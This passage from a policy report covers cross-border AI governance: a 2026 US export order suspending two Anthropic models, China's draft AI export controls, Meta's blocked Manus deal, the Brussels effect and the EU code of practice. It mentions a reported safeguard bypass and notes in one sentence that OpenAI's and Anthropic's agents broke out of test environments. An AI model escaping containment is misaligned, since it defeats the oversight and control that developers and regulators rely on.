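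On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He required the company to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country.

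CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that Lutnick had not ordered a general shutdown. But Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that a business whose software automatically sent requests to the models might also have to work out which of its own staff and contractors were foreign.

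Lutnick acted through an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to American exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment about specific customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes the breadth of this one as unprecedented. According to Mayer Brown, it relied on two provisions:

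- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Lutnick gave this risk as his reason, as Reuters reported in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

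Both provisions were doubtful grounds for such a broad order. The second concerns named countries, but the order kept out Canadians and Britons as well as Russians. Commerce had never before treated a model itself as a controlled item, and it contradicted the advisory opinions still on BIS's website by treating use over the internet as an export.

On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act sets for emerging technologies. They also asked about the evidence, whether rival models had the same ability, and what Anthropic would have to do to regain access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review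 and that the law didn't require one. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down (The Next Web, 2026). The government withdrew the controls a week later, which probably left the court little to decide.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The company later tested other models on the same vulnerabilities and found that several less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could also identify them. If so, the order kept foreigners from an ability they could get from a Chinese competitor. Anthropic had an incentive to play down the danger, and the government has not published its own assessment. Administration officials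 said that the company had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns. Nayyar cites press reports that the administration also objected because Anthropic had, without its approval, given Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications company with links to China.

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The approved list reportedly included more than 100 American companies and government agencies. He reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, while Anthropic continued to consult the government about which other partners could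 use Mythos 5.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the changes the company had made in the meantime. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique Amazon had found. The classifier stops the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. The company also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about ways around its safeguards, and computing power for joint research.

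An export control thus produced something close to a safety review before release, though no statute provided for one. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools" at its disposal if they didn't follow the voluntary process. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire Not Peace Treaty* (2026) argues convincingly that this makes the process coercive in practice.

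### Allies that lost access

The United States did not consult its allies before acting. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but British users lost the model along with everyone else. Axios reports that the loss weakened allies' cyber capabilities, and the approvals of 26 June went to American organisations. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, who was hosting a G7 summit that month, called the controls "strictly nationalist" and warned that the United States could cut off access from one day to the next.

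Having data centres at home gives a country little protection. Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). Foreign cloud companies manage most of the rest remotely, and the servers could become unusable if those companies or their governments cut off access.

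The episode also weakens a regulating state's bargaining position, because a government that fears losing an American model can't easily threaten to block it. Drafters may want to check which public services rely on the model, and how quickly they could move to another, before making market access depend on strict conditions.

### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of controlled technology exports. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) shows that the catalogue bans the export of some technologies and restricts the export of many more. The proposal would ban the export of 14 of the additions and require a licence to export the other 26. The proposed bans include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive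 national data and of AI agents that serve national defence, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

The exemptions are broad. Foreign customers could still use Chinese models through programming interfaces, websites and apps, even if the models contain restricted technology. Technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers would also be exempt. Simplified licensing would apply to new open-source exports and to Chinese companies that run their own computing centres overseas.

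A Brazilian company could therefore keep sending requests to a DeepSeek model on servers in China, but if the model contained restricted technology, DeepSeek would need permission to install it on a server in Brazil. Lutnick's letter covered a Brazilian company's requests to an American model even though the model never left its servers. The Chinese approach is much easier to comply with, because a developer knows where it has installed its model but often doesn't know who is using it.

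| | American chip rules | Lutnick's letter to Anthropic | China's draft controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs permission | Sales of advanced chips to restricted buyers, including chips made abroad with American technology | Any access to two models by a foreign national | Transfer or overseas deployment of restricted AI technology |
| Use over the internet | Not an export, on BIS's earlier view | Covered | Exempt |
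| How companies learn of the rule | Published regulations and guidance | Private letter | Published draft, open for comment for a month |
| Position in late 2026 | In force, with uncertain enforcement | Withdrawn on 30 June | Comments closed on 15 November, with registration of some transfers already required |

Exporters had to start registering certain transfers the day the draft appeared. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). For an open-weight model, registration before release is the state's last chance to intervene.

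The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, including AI that writes and alters malicious software by itself. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the ministry also presented the revision as routine and not directed at any country. The exemption for online use may not be permanent. Reuters reported in July that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

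### Meta's purchase of Manus

China has also used investment law to keep AI technology from leaving the country. Manus is an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports. Its developer, the start-up Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025, it moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore and laid off employees in China. Meta bought the company that December for about $2 billion.

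The Chinese government opened a review soon after Meta and Manus announced the deal. In March 2026 it summoned Manus's two founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country, according to Quartz (2026). Meta said the purchase was lawful. On 27 April China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, prohibited the investment and told the parties to withdraw. The agency gave no detailed reasons in its one-line statement, which is quoted in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026).

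The law firm O'Melveny points out that the order named the Manus "project" rather than a legal entity. It reads this as a sign that China will look past a company's place of registration if its technology, founders or research came from the mainland. A drafter who needs to cover companies that move abroad could adopt the same approach, though a law this broad makes it hard for a company to know when it is no longer covered.

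Meta complied, although the sale had already closed. By June it had cut Manus off from its data systems (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*), and the original investors were planning to buy the company back. In August Manus announced that it would operate independently again. It told some users to save their work before it deleted data created since Meta took over, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

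China could not seize a company in Singapore, but it could ban the founders from travelling, and that ban may have mattered more than the order itself. It will also influence people who have yet to start a company. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* quotes Duncan Clark, a consultant and early adviser to Alibaba, on the lesson he drew: "if you start in China, you stay in China". An ambitious founder could conclude that it is better to start somewhere else.

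### Whether supply controls can serve safety

Chip controls can affect a company that needs the chips even if, like Clearview AI, it has no presence in the regulating state and ignores its fines. Few governments can use them. The United States has chip designs, design software and chipmaking machines, the Netherlands has the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and Taiwan has the leading factories. China has rare earths and popular models. Most other countries have nothing that a frontier developer couldn't buy elsewhere within months. They could still join an allied licensing scheme and might at least influence its conditions.

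These controls also fit security aims better than safety aims. Chip rules limit how much computing a rival can buy, but a developer with fewer chips doesn't necessarily test its models more carefully, and may skip tests to save computing. The order against Anthropic had a similar mismatch, because a flaw in a model's safeguards is just as dangerous when an American criminal exploits it as when a foreign one does, but export law gave Lutnick power only over foreigners. Americans lost access too because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreigners.

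In principle, an export licence could carry safety conditions. For example, a government could supply chips to a foreign data centre only if the operator let outside evaluators test any frontier model trained there. The condition would need a published standard and regular checks, and BIS already struggles to locate the chips it controls. For models, Anthropic has proposed a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. A legislature that took this up should at least set criteria for blocking a release and a deadline for the decision, and provide a right of appeal. It should also decide in advance how allied governments would keep access in an emergency.

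To limit evasion of export controls, the Atlantic Council recommends that sellers identify the real owners of each customer and reseller, and that governments track key individuals as well as company names. It compares AI with the spyware trade, where companies set up subsidiaries in other countries whenever one government tightened its rules. These measures would make evasion harder, but they would also require honest customers to hand over more information.

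Critics also say that controls push other countries to build substitutes. Supporters of the chip controls reply that China was subsidising its own chip industry long before 2022 and would have continued without them. They also doubt that the substitutes will be good enough. Representative Amo's letter cites an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, which argues that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should remain. Limits on chipmaking machines strengthen the supporters' case, because China has to develop its own machines before it can make the best chips in large numbers. Supporters therefore argue that the controls gain time, even if China eventually catches up.

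That reply is much weaker for models. A chip industry takes many years to build, but a company that loses an American model can often switch to a Chinese one within days, and no government can recall weights the company has already downloaded. Nayyar reports that many organisations are already turning to Chinese models because they are cheaper. Europe's own alternative will take longer. The French developer Mistral is far behind its American rivals, and in 2025 the EU had about 4.8% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, compared with 74% for the United States. Foreign customers' contracts will show early how much influence Washington is losing. If banks and hospitals in allied countries start requiring a backup model that the United States can't switch off, the next order like Lutnick's will have less effect.

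## Relying on market size to change conduct worldwide

Few governments control a chip or machine that frontier developers need, but many govern a market where developers want to keep selling. A rule for products sold in that market can spread through the de facto Brussels effect, in which developers apply the rule worldwide to avoid paying for a second version. The name comes from the EU's record of setting standards that companies follow far outside Europe.

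If a developer removes a dangerous ability from its model to satisfy European officials and sells the same model in Brazil, Brazilians are safer although no European law applies to them. But the company can switch to two versions whenever that becomes cheaper, without breaking European law.

### Bradford's five conditions

In the best-known explanation of this effect, *The Brussels Effect*, the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2012) argued that only the EU could then set global standards on its own in fields as different as antitrust, privacy and the environment, and that other states could do little to stop it. Her theory requires five conditions: a large market, the capacity to write and enforce good rules, rules stricter than those elsewhere, customers who cannot move away, and a product that is hard to vary by country.

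The EU's market is probably large enough for its rules to change AI companies' conduct worldwide. Siegmann and Anderljung's *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compared three estimates of the EU's share of the world AI market: about 20% based on spending, 22% based on the European Commission's comparison with software, and 15% based on the EU's share of world output. It concluded that the share was unlikely to be below 15%. None of these estimates measures sales of frontier models, which were a tiny business in 2022.

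Siegmann and Anderljung add that an industry needs companies that sell in many countries for a state's rules to spread abroad. EU chemical rules spread because chemical companies trade worldwide, while EU rules on metals did not, because most metal companies sell in one region. Frontier AI is more like chemicals, but Siegmann and Anderljung expected less effect on Chinese technology companies, which in 2022 mostly sold at home or already had separate products for foreign customers.

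The EU's capacity is harder to judge. The AI Office knew enough to find OpenAI's and Anthropic's first documents on the summer's break-ins insufficient. But the Commission has had enforcement powers only since August 2026 and has not yet made a developer change a frontier model.

A rule changes conduct abroad only if it requires something companies would not otherwise do. As American states pass their own frontier laws, the EU therefore has less room to change what American developers do at home, although its rules are stricter in some respects, such as their lower computing threshold.

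A factory can move to a country with laxer rules, but its customers usually stay put. The same is true of most AI users, although a multinational bank could have its New York office run a model that its Paris office can't get. Customers can also switch models. If compliance makes an American model slower or more expensive in Europe, some firms will download a Chinese one instead, and the American developer will have less reason to stay in the European market. Training can move as easily as a factory, so a rule that applied only to training inside the EU would mostly drive training elsewhere.

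### What a developer can split by country

Frontier models meet the last condition only in part. Siegmann and Anderljung distinguish early "forking", where a company separates two versions at the start of development, from late forking, where it changes one version near the end. A company that forks early pays for much of the development twice. Late forking can be very cheap. Tesla, for example, used a software update to limit its driver-assistance system in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

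| What the rule requires | Can a developer do it for one country only? |
|---|---|
| Leave certain material out of the training data | Only by training a second model |
| Protect the model's weights from theft | Hardly, because a thief needs only one copy |
| Test the model for dangerous abilities | No, because the results hold wherever the company sells the same model |
| Refuse or filter dangerous requests | Yes, by checking where the user is |
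| Tell users they are talking to an AI | Yes, with a line of text |
| Wait until the tests are finished before release | Yes, by releasing the model elsewhere first |
| Report incidents to the regulator | Yes |

Testing requirements only partly carry over to other countries. When a company tests a model for Europe, what it learns about the model's dangers applies everywhere, but it can respond with a filter that works only for European accounts. A drafter who wants the protection to spread has to require a change to the model itself, and can expect more resistance because such changes are expensive.

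How easily a company can treat customers differently also depends on how the law divides them. Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to separate European customers cheaply, for instance by checking their IP addresses. The US order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 divided people by nationality instead, and Americans lost access too because Anthropic couldn't tell who was foreign.

Open-weight models are harder to vary by region than models offered only through an interface. The developer can publish a European version without certain abilities, but Europeans can still download the version published elsewhere. A developer that wants to obey a European rule about what its weights can do may have to follow the rule worldwide or forbid European use in its licence, which won't stop everyone.

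### Comply everywhere, comply locally or stay away

A developer facing a new rule has to decide whether to stay in the market and, if so, whether to apply the rule elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung set this out as a decision tree and an inequality, which five yearly amounts can express in simpler form:

- *P* is the profit the developer makes in the regulating state, before the cost of the rule.
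- *F* is the fixed cost of compliance, which is the same however many customers the company has.
- *L* is the running cost of complying in the regulating state, including lost sales.
- *E* is the running cost of extending compliance to the rest of the world, again including lost sales.
- *D* is the cost of keeping a second version for everyone else.

Comparing the options in pairs gives three inequalities:

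- Complying everywhere is better than complying locally if *E* < *D*.
- Complying locally is better than staying away if *F* + *L* + *D* < *P*.
- Complying everywhere is better than staying away if *F* + *L* + *E* < *P*.

A hypothetical developer has $10 billion in yearly revenue and keeps half of it after the cost of serving customers. One state provides 20% of the revenue, so the developer makes $1 billion in profit there. Another provides 3%, so the developer makes $150 million there. Each state considers three rules, whose costs are also hypothetical.

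The data rule requires the developer to remove instructions for making biological weapons from its training data. Removing them costs $80 million, and the developer also loses 0.1% of revenue wherever it sells the cleaned model, because some scientists find it less useful. Keeping a separate version for other markets would require a second training run, at $500 million a year. The strict data rule differs only in its fixed cost, which is $200 million instead of $80 million. The filter rule requires the model to refuse a wide range of political questions. The filter costs $20 million to build and reduces revenue by 3% wherever it applies, but the developer can limit it to one country for $10 million.

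| Rule | State's share of revenue | Profit at stake | Cost of complying everywhere | Cost of complying locally | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data rule | 20% | $1,000m | $90m | $582m | Everywhere |
| Data rule | 3% | $150m | $90m | $580m | Everywhere |
| Strict data rule | 20% | $1,000m | $210m | $702m | Everywhere |
| Strict data rule | 3% | $150m | $210m | $700m | Stay away |
| Filter rule | 20% | $1,000m | $320m | $90m | Locally |
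| Filter rule | 3% | $150m | $320m | $39m | Locally |

In these figures, market size mainly determines whether the developer stays, and the type of rule determines whether the rule spreads. Even the small state can change the product worldwide with the ordinary data rule, but it loses the product if it imposes the strict rule. The large state keeps most of its bargaining power under the strict rule. Neither state can get the filter applied worldwide, because the developer can easily turn it off elsewhere.

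Real decisions are more complicated. Many AI companies lose money and care more about future customers than this year's profit, so they may stay in a market that looks unprofitable. A company may also leave a profitable market because it fears that other governments will demand the same. Customers abroad may also value compliance. If hospitals outside Europe come to see European testing as a mark of quality, *E* falls and could even become a gain.

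### Why a London effect is harder to obtain

Britain makes up around 3% of the world economy, although a particular developer might earn a larger or smaller share of its revenue there. Caputo and colleagues hoped for a "London effect", a British version of the Brussels effect, but with a market this small, that is possible only if the rule is fairly cheap to follow. In the example, the developer leaves the small state if a rule costs it more than $150 million a year.

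Britain would also be legislating after the EU and California. If its rule matched theirs, developers could comply at almost no extra cost, but they would not change their conduct. To change it, Britain would have to require something new, and developers would weigh the whole extra cost against their British sales alone.

Britain's reliance on foreign models also makes a threat to exclude a developer less credible. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) points out that the country has no general-purpose model developer of its own.

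Britain's best chance is probably a rule that costs little and applies to something a company does only once per model. For example, Britain could require developers to let the AI Security Institute test a model for one or two severe dangers before release. If the institute found a flaw and the developer fixed it in the model itself, users everywhere would benefit, but Britain would still depend on the developer to make the fix worldwide.

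Small states can also combine their markets. If four states with 3% each adopted the strict data rule in identical form, the developer would have $600 million in profit at stake and would pay $210 million to comply everywhere, so the rule would work. If each state added its own requirements, the cost of complying would rise again.

### Evasion, lobbying and delay

Companies can do more than comply with a government's rules or leave its market. The legal scholar Filippo Lancieri argues in *AI regulation* that they act strategically while governments use AI, privacy and intellectual property rules to compete with one another. A company can exploit differences between national rules, which economists call regulatory arbitrage, or try to shape the rules in its own interest, which is known as capture. When governments write their own strict rules, the market can fragment, while looser coordination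 leaves gaps for companies to use. Lancieri expects some countries with similar interests to form clubs with common rules, while conflicting interests push others towards isolation.

A developer could also stay in the market and ignore the data rule, which would save it $90 million a year but risk a fine. The EU's ceiling of 3% of worldwide turnover would limit that fine to $300 million for this company. If fines were the only risk, compliance would be cheaper only if the yearly chance of the maximum fine were above 30%. A lost contract or an order to withdraw the model could matter more than the fine, but a regulator that rarely investigates can't expect a strict rule to change conduct even at home, let alone abroad.

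A company can also wait in the hope that the rule will change. In November 2025, the EU proposed postponing key parts of the AI Act as part of a wider effort to simplify its digital laws. Williams (2025) reports in *EU delays AI Act, sparking uncertainty & compliance concerns* that business leaders and technology experts criticised the move while companies were still working out how to prepare. A company that had already paid for compliance could be at a disadvantage to one that had waited, so more companies may wait the next time the EU sets a deadline.

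The postponement applied mainly to high-risk systems, such as hiring software. The rules for general-purpose models kept the dates given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), so the delay gave frontier developers no direct relief from their main duties. It may, however, have made them less sure that the EU will keep to its later plans.

### What a 2022 forecast expected

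Siegmann and Anderljung made their forecast when the AI Act was still a draft. They broke Bradford's conditions into smaller parts and applied them to the draft's duties and to the industries it would cover. They also studied how earlier EU laws on data protection, product liability and product safety had spread. They stated their conclusions in terms such as "likely" or "plausibly", without numerical probabilities.

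They thought companies were most likely to apply the rules worldwide for medical devices. A manufacturer that sold a second version might have to repeat expensive studies of safety and effectiveness, and most manufacturers already sold one version everywhere. They were less sure about software for hiring and managing workers. They expected little effect on credit scoring or government systems, whose markets are mostly regional. They also expected little effect from the Act's bans, which remove products from Europe without changing what companies sell elsewhere.

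Among the duties for high-risk systems, they thought risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity were the most likely to spread. A company might use one risk-management process for its whole business because running two would be inconvenient. They thought human oversight was less likely to spread, since hiring people to watch a system costs more with every additional customer.

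The draft EU AI Act did not yet cover foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products. Siegmann and Anderljung thought some of these models would spread EU requirements abroad if the final Act covered them and compliance meant changing how developers trained them. The Act now covers them as general-purpose models, but most of its safety duties involve testing, documentation, security and safeguards, which usually don't require a separate training run.

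Because the high-risk rules were postponed, the most confident part of the forecast remains largely untested. The best available comparison is still the GDPR. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a finding that 58% of popular websites offered Americans both the right to have their data erased and the right to take it elsewhere. That is a substantial effect for a foreign law, but the other 42% didn't offer both rights, even though doing so was fairly inexpensive.

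### Models that reached Europe late or not at all

A developer that releases a model in the United States but holds it back in Europe has chosen to stay away, at least for a time. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), looks for such cases among 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK.

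These percentages include delays for any reason. The researchers found 68 cases, which seem to count the EU and the UK separately, since 11% and 7% of 375 are about 41 and 26. They used public sources to judge the most likely cause of each case and tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation. In nine others, the main cause appeared to be something else, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

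Most of the regulatory cases involved data protection law, especially its rules on training with personal data. Images, audio and live video seemed to cause more trouble than text. The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission couldn't yet enforce them. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) likewise reports that the GDPR accounted for most of the regulatory delays.

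The study is weakest where it attributes causes, which it does only "tentatively". Companies may blame a regulator when their product isn't ready, or keep quiet about a regulator that worries them. Nobody can observe when a model would have become available in Paris without the GDPR. The sample also leaves out xAI and the Chinese developers, and a simple count gives a minor update the same weight as a major new model.

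Comparing Britain with the EU is more informative, because their data protection laws are much alike. The researchers think the EU had more delays because its authorities enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. If so, regulators can prevent some delays without weakening the law by publishing guidance early. A large market also doesn't guarantee early access, since the EU had more delays than Britain despite its much bigger market.

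Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK, the highest rates of the four companies. Delays generally became less common, perhaps because regulators had clarified the rules or because the companies had become more commercial. British users never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on GovAI's chosen measure of capability. EU users waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while it held that position, although developers in the EU could use it through its programming interface from the start.

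In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a public release in the EU or the UK, though some models went only to selected organisations. The researchers suggest that, since June's export controls, American national security policy may be a bigger obstacle to European access than European regulation. Smith uses the 7% figure to argue that regulation "is already delaying" British access, but the figure covers eight years and several causes, and there were no such delays in the most recent months of the data.

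*Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, thinks policymakers should take delays into account when they design AI rules. That is sensible advice, but a count of delays can't show whether a rule did more good than harm. A model that arrives two months late because its developer was fixing a privacy problem may be better for users than one that arrives on time.

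The study can't measure the Brussels effect either. If a developer changed its model for everyone to satisfy European law and then released it everywhere on the same day, the study would record no European delay. To find such changes, researchers would have to look at what companies did to their models before release.

### Who signed the EU's code of practice

A company that signs the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models can expect more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories also expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance in other ways.

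About 26 companies signed the EU's AI code of practice at first, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) page listed 21 full signatories. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada and Mistral from France. Many of the others are smaller European firms that don't train frontier models.

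xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, a choice it announced in July 2025 (Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025)). It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign any of the code, and no major Chinese developer is on the list. The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, Bertuzzi reports, though Meta's refusal shows that a large company could decline.

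De Biase (2026) reports in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* that in the summer of 2026 Meta did accept a separate EU code, on marking content made with AI. A company can thus reject one set of European rules and accept another, so it makes little sense to ask whether the EU has influence over Meta in general.

### Whether signatories changed what they do elsewhere

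When the code came out, Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) predicted that it would have a global impact, but noted that experts disagreed about how far other countries would follow EU rules on AI. In a talk titled *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos of the French non-profit SaferAI predicted that the code would significantly affect companies' practices by mid-2026. There is little public evidence of such a change so far.

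OpenAI is the clearest example of a company using one set of documents for several governments. In May 2026, it published a Frontier Governance Framework that covers both the EU code and California's frontier AI law (OpenAI, 2026). This saves the company from writing two frameworks, which is how we would expect the Brussels effect to begin. But OpenAI says its older Preparedness Framework, in place since 2023, is still the foundation of its approach. The new document explains how existing practices fit the law, and California's requirements might have prompted much of the document even without the EU's.

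OpenAI gives a similar account of its decision to sign. Its *A Primer on the EU AI Act* presents the code as reinforcing measures the company had already pioneered. A company has an obvious interest in claiming that it was responsible before the law required it, but other evidence partly supports the claim. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, an Oxford study, compared the code's safety measures with companies' published documents and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures.

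This makes the code easier to accept but limits how much it can change. If five companies already say they do something, the code may mainly affect the companies that don't, or keep the five from dropping the practice under competitive pressure. The second effect could be valuable but almost invisible, because nothing would appear to change. The published passages also show only what companies say they do. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the code before their agents broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026.

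The marking of AI-generated content is a better candidate for a real change. OpenAI says in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) that it is extending its marks from images to audio and working on text, in line with its commitments under the EU's marking code. If OpenAI puts the same marks on files made by American users, the code will have helped to change a product outside Europe. But OpenAI was already marking images before it endorsed the code, so the code would be at most partly responsible.

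Some duties reach the rest of the world because they require publication. The AI Act makes developers publish a summary of the data they used to train a model, and a researcher in Kenya can read it as easily as one in Brussels. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found many gaps. Most providers said they had used Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, but not which version, so readers couldn't tell which pages were used to train the model. When companies only partly comply in Europe, readers elsewhere get the same incomplete information.

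A regulator can check for a Brussels effect fairly easily by opening one account in Paris and another in Texas, sending both the same risky requests, and comparing the answers, warnings and marks. To check for changes to the model itself, it can ask the developer whether customers outside the EU receive the same weights, and require a dated record of when and why the company adopted each safeguard. If a safeguard predates the law or applies only to the Paris account, officials shouldn't count it as a worldwide effect of the law.

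## Relying on another country's regulator

A government that lacks the staff to examine a frontier model may be able to rely on a foreign regulator that does have the staff. It keeps its own rule but accepts the foreign regulator's tests or supervision as proof that a developer meets it. A sale in its own territory still triggers the rule, as in Scott's territorial extension. If two states do this for each other, lawyers call it mutual recognition.

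The main reason to rely on another country's regulator is to save money. The American government's testing centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026). Few other governments are likely to spend as much as Britain. Developers also have a security reason to prefer a single examiner, since each extra government with access to an unreleased model adds a place where someone could steal it or learn how the company built it.

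### Setting up the arrangement

A state that wants to rely on a foreign authority has to take five steps:

1. The legislature defines the outcome it wants, for example that independent experts have tested a model for help with biological weapons before its release, with the safeguards switched off. If the law prescribes a detailed procedure instead, hardly any foreign regime will match it.
2. Officials assess the foreign regime, including its staff, budget and record of enforcement. A strict statute is worth little if nobody checks whether companies obey it.
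3. The two authorities agree on what they will share, how quickly and under what secrecy rules. The relying authority needs at least the test results and prompt notice of serious incidents.
4. Officials review the arrangement regularly. It helps if recognition expires on a fixed date, because letting it lapse causes less diplomatic trouble than revoking it.
5. The state keeps a power to act alone in an emergency, whatever the foreign authority has concluded.

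The state should agree on information sharing with the foreign authority before granting recognition, because the authority will have less reason to hand over its files once it has the recognition it wanted.

### Examples from finance, data protection and aviation

The EU relies on other countries' financial regulators through equivalence decisions. One example is its treatment of clearing houses, which stand between the buyers and sellers of derivatives and pay if one side defaults. A foreign clearing house can serve European banks only if the European Commission has decided that its home country's rules and supervision are equivalent to the EU's. The EU's markets authority must also recognise the clearing house and agree with its home supervisor on how to cooperate. Since 2020, the authority has directly supervised foreign clearing houses whose failure could threaten the EU's financial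 stability. A frontier AI law could similarly accept home-state supervision for most developers and question the few most important ones directly.

A government can also use equivalence as leverage in other negotiations. In 2019 the EU let its equivalence decision for Swiss stock exchanges lapse because talks on a wider treaty with Switzerland had stalled, although Swiss supervision was no worse than before. Switzerland responded by restricting trade in Swiss shares on EU exchanges. A developer that builds its compliance around an equivalence decision therefore risks losing that decision for political as well as legal reasons.

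In data protection, adequacy decisions cover a country's law as a whole. Under the GDPR, companies can freely send personal data to a country if the European Commission finds that its law protects the data to a standard "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The Commission must review each decision at least every four years. The EU's Court of Justice struck down decisions on the United States in 2015 and 2020, mainly because American intelligence agencies had too much access to Europeans' data and Europeans had too little legal recourse. The Commission adopted a third in 2023. Court review is a useful check because stopping data flows across the Atlantic would be very expensive, which gives the Commission a strong reason to find American law adequate.

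Aviation authorities accept each other's technical findings. The authority in the manufacturer's home country certifies an aircraft's design, and authorities elsewhere validate the certificate, usually after examining only selected points. A US-EU agreement in force since 2011 sets out how far each side accepts the other's findings. Each side has a large manufacturer, Boeing in the United States and Airbus in the EU, so each needs the other's approval and knows how to do the other's job. Frontier AI has no such balance, because American companies dominate it outside China.

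| Form | What the state accepts | What protects it | A version for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence for clearing houses | Home-state supervision of a recognised company | Direct supervision of the most important companies | Rely on the home state for most developers and question the largest directly |
| Adequacy for personal data | A whole country's legal protection | Regular review and challenges in court | Treat developers from an approved country as compliant |
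| Aircraft certification | A foreign authority's findings about a design | Limited checks of its own and the right to ground the aircraft | Accept foreign test results and repeat a few of the tests |

### How reliance failed with the Boeing 737 MAX

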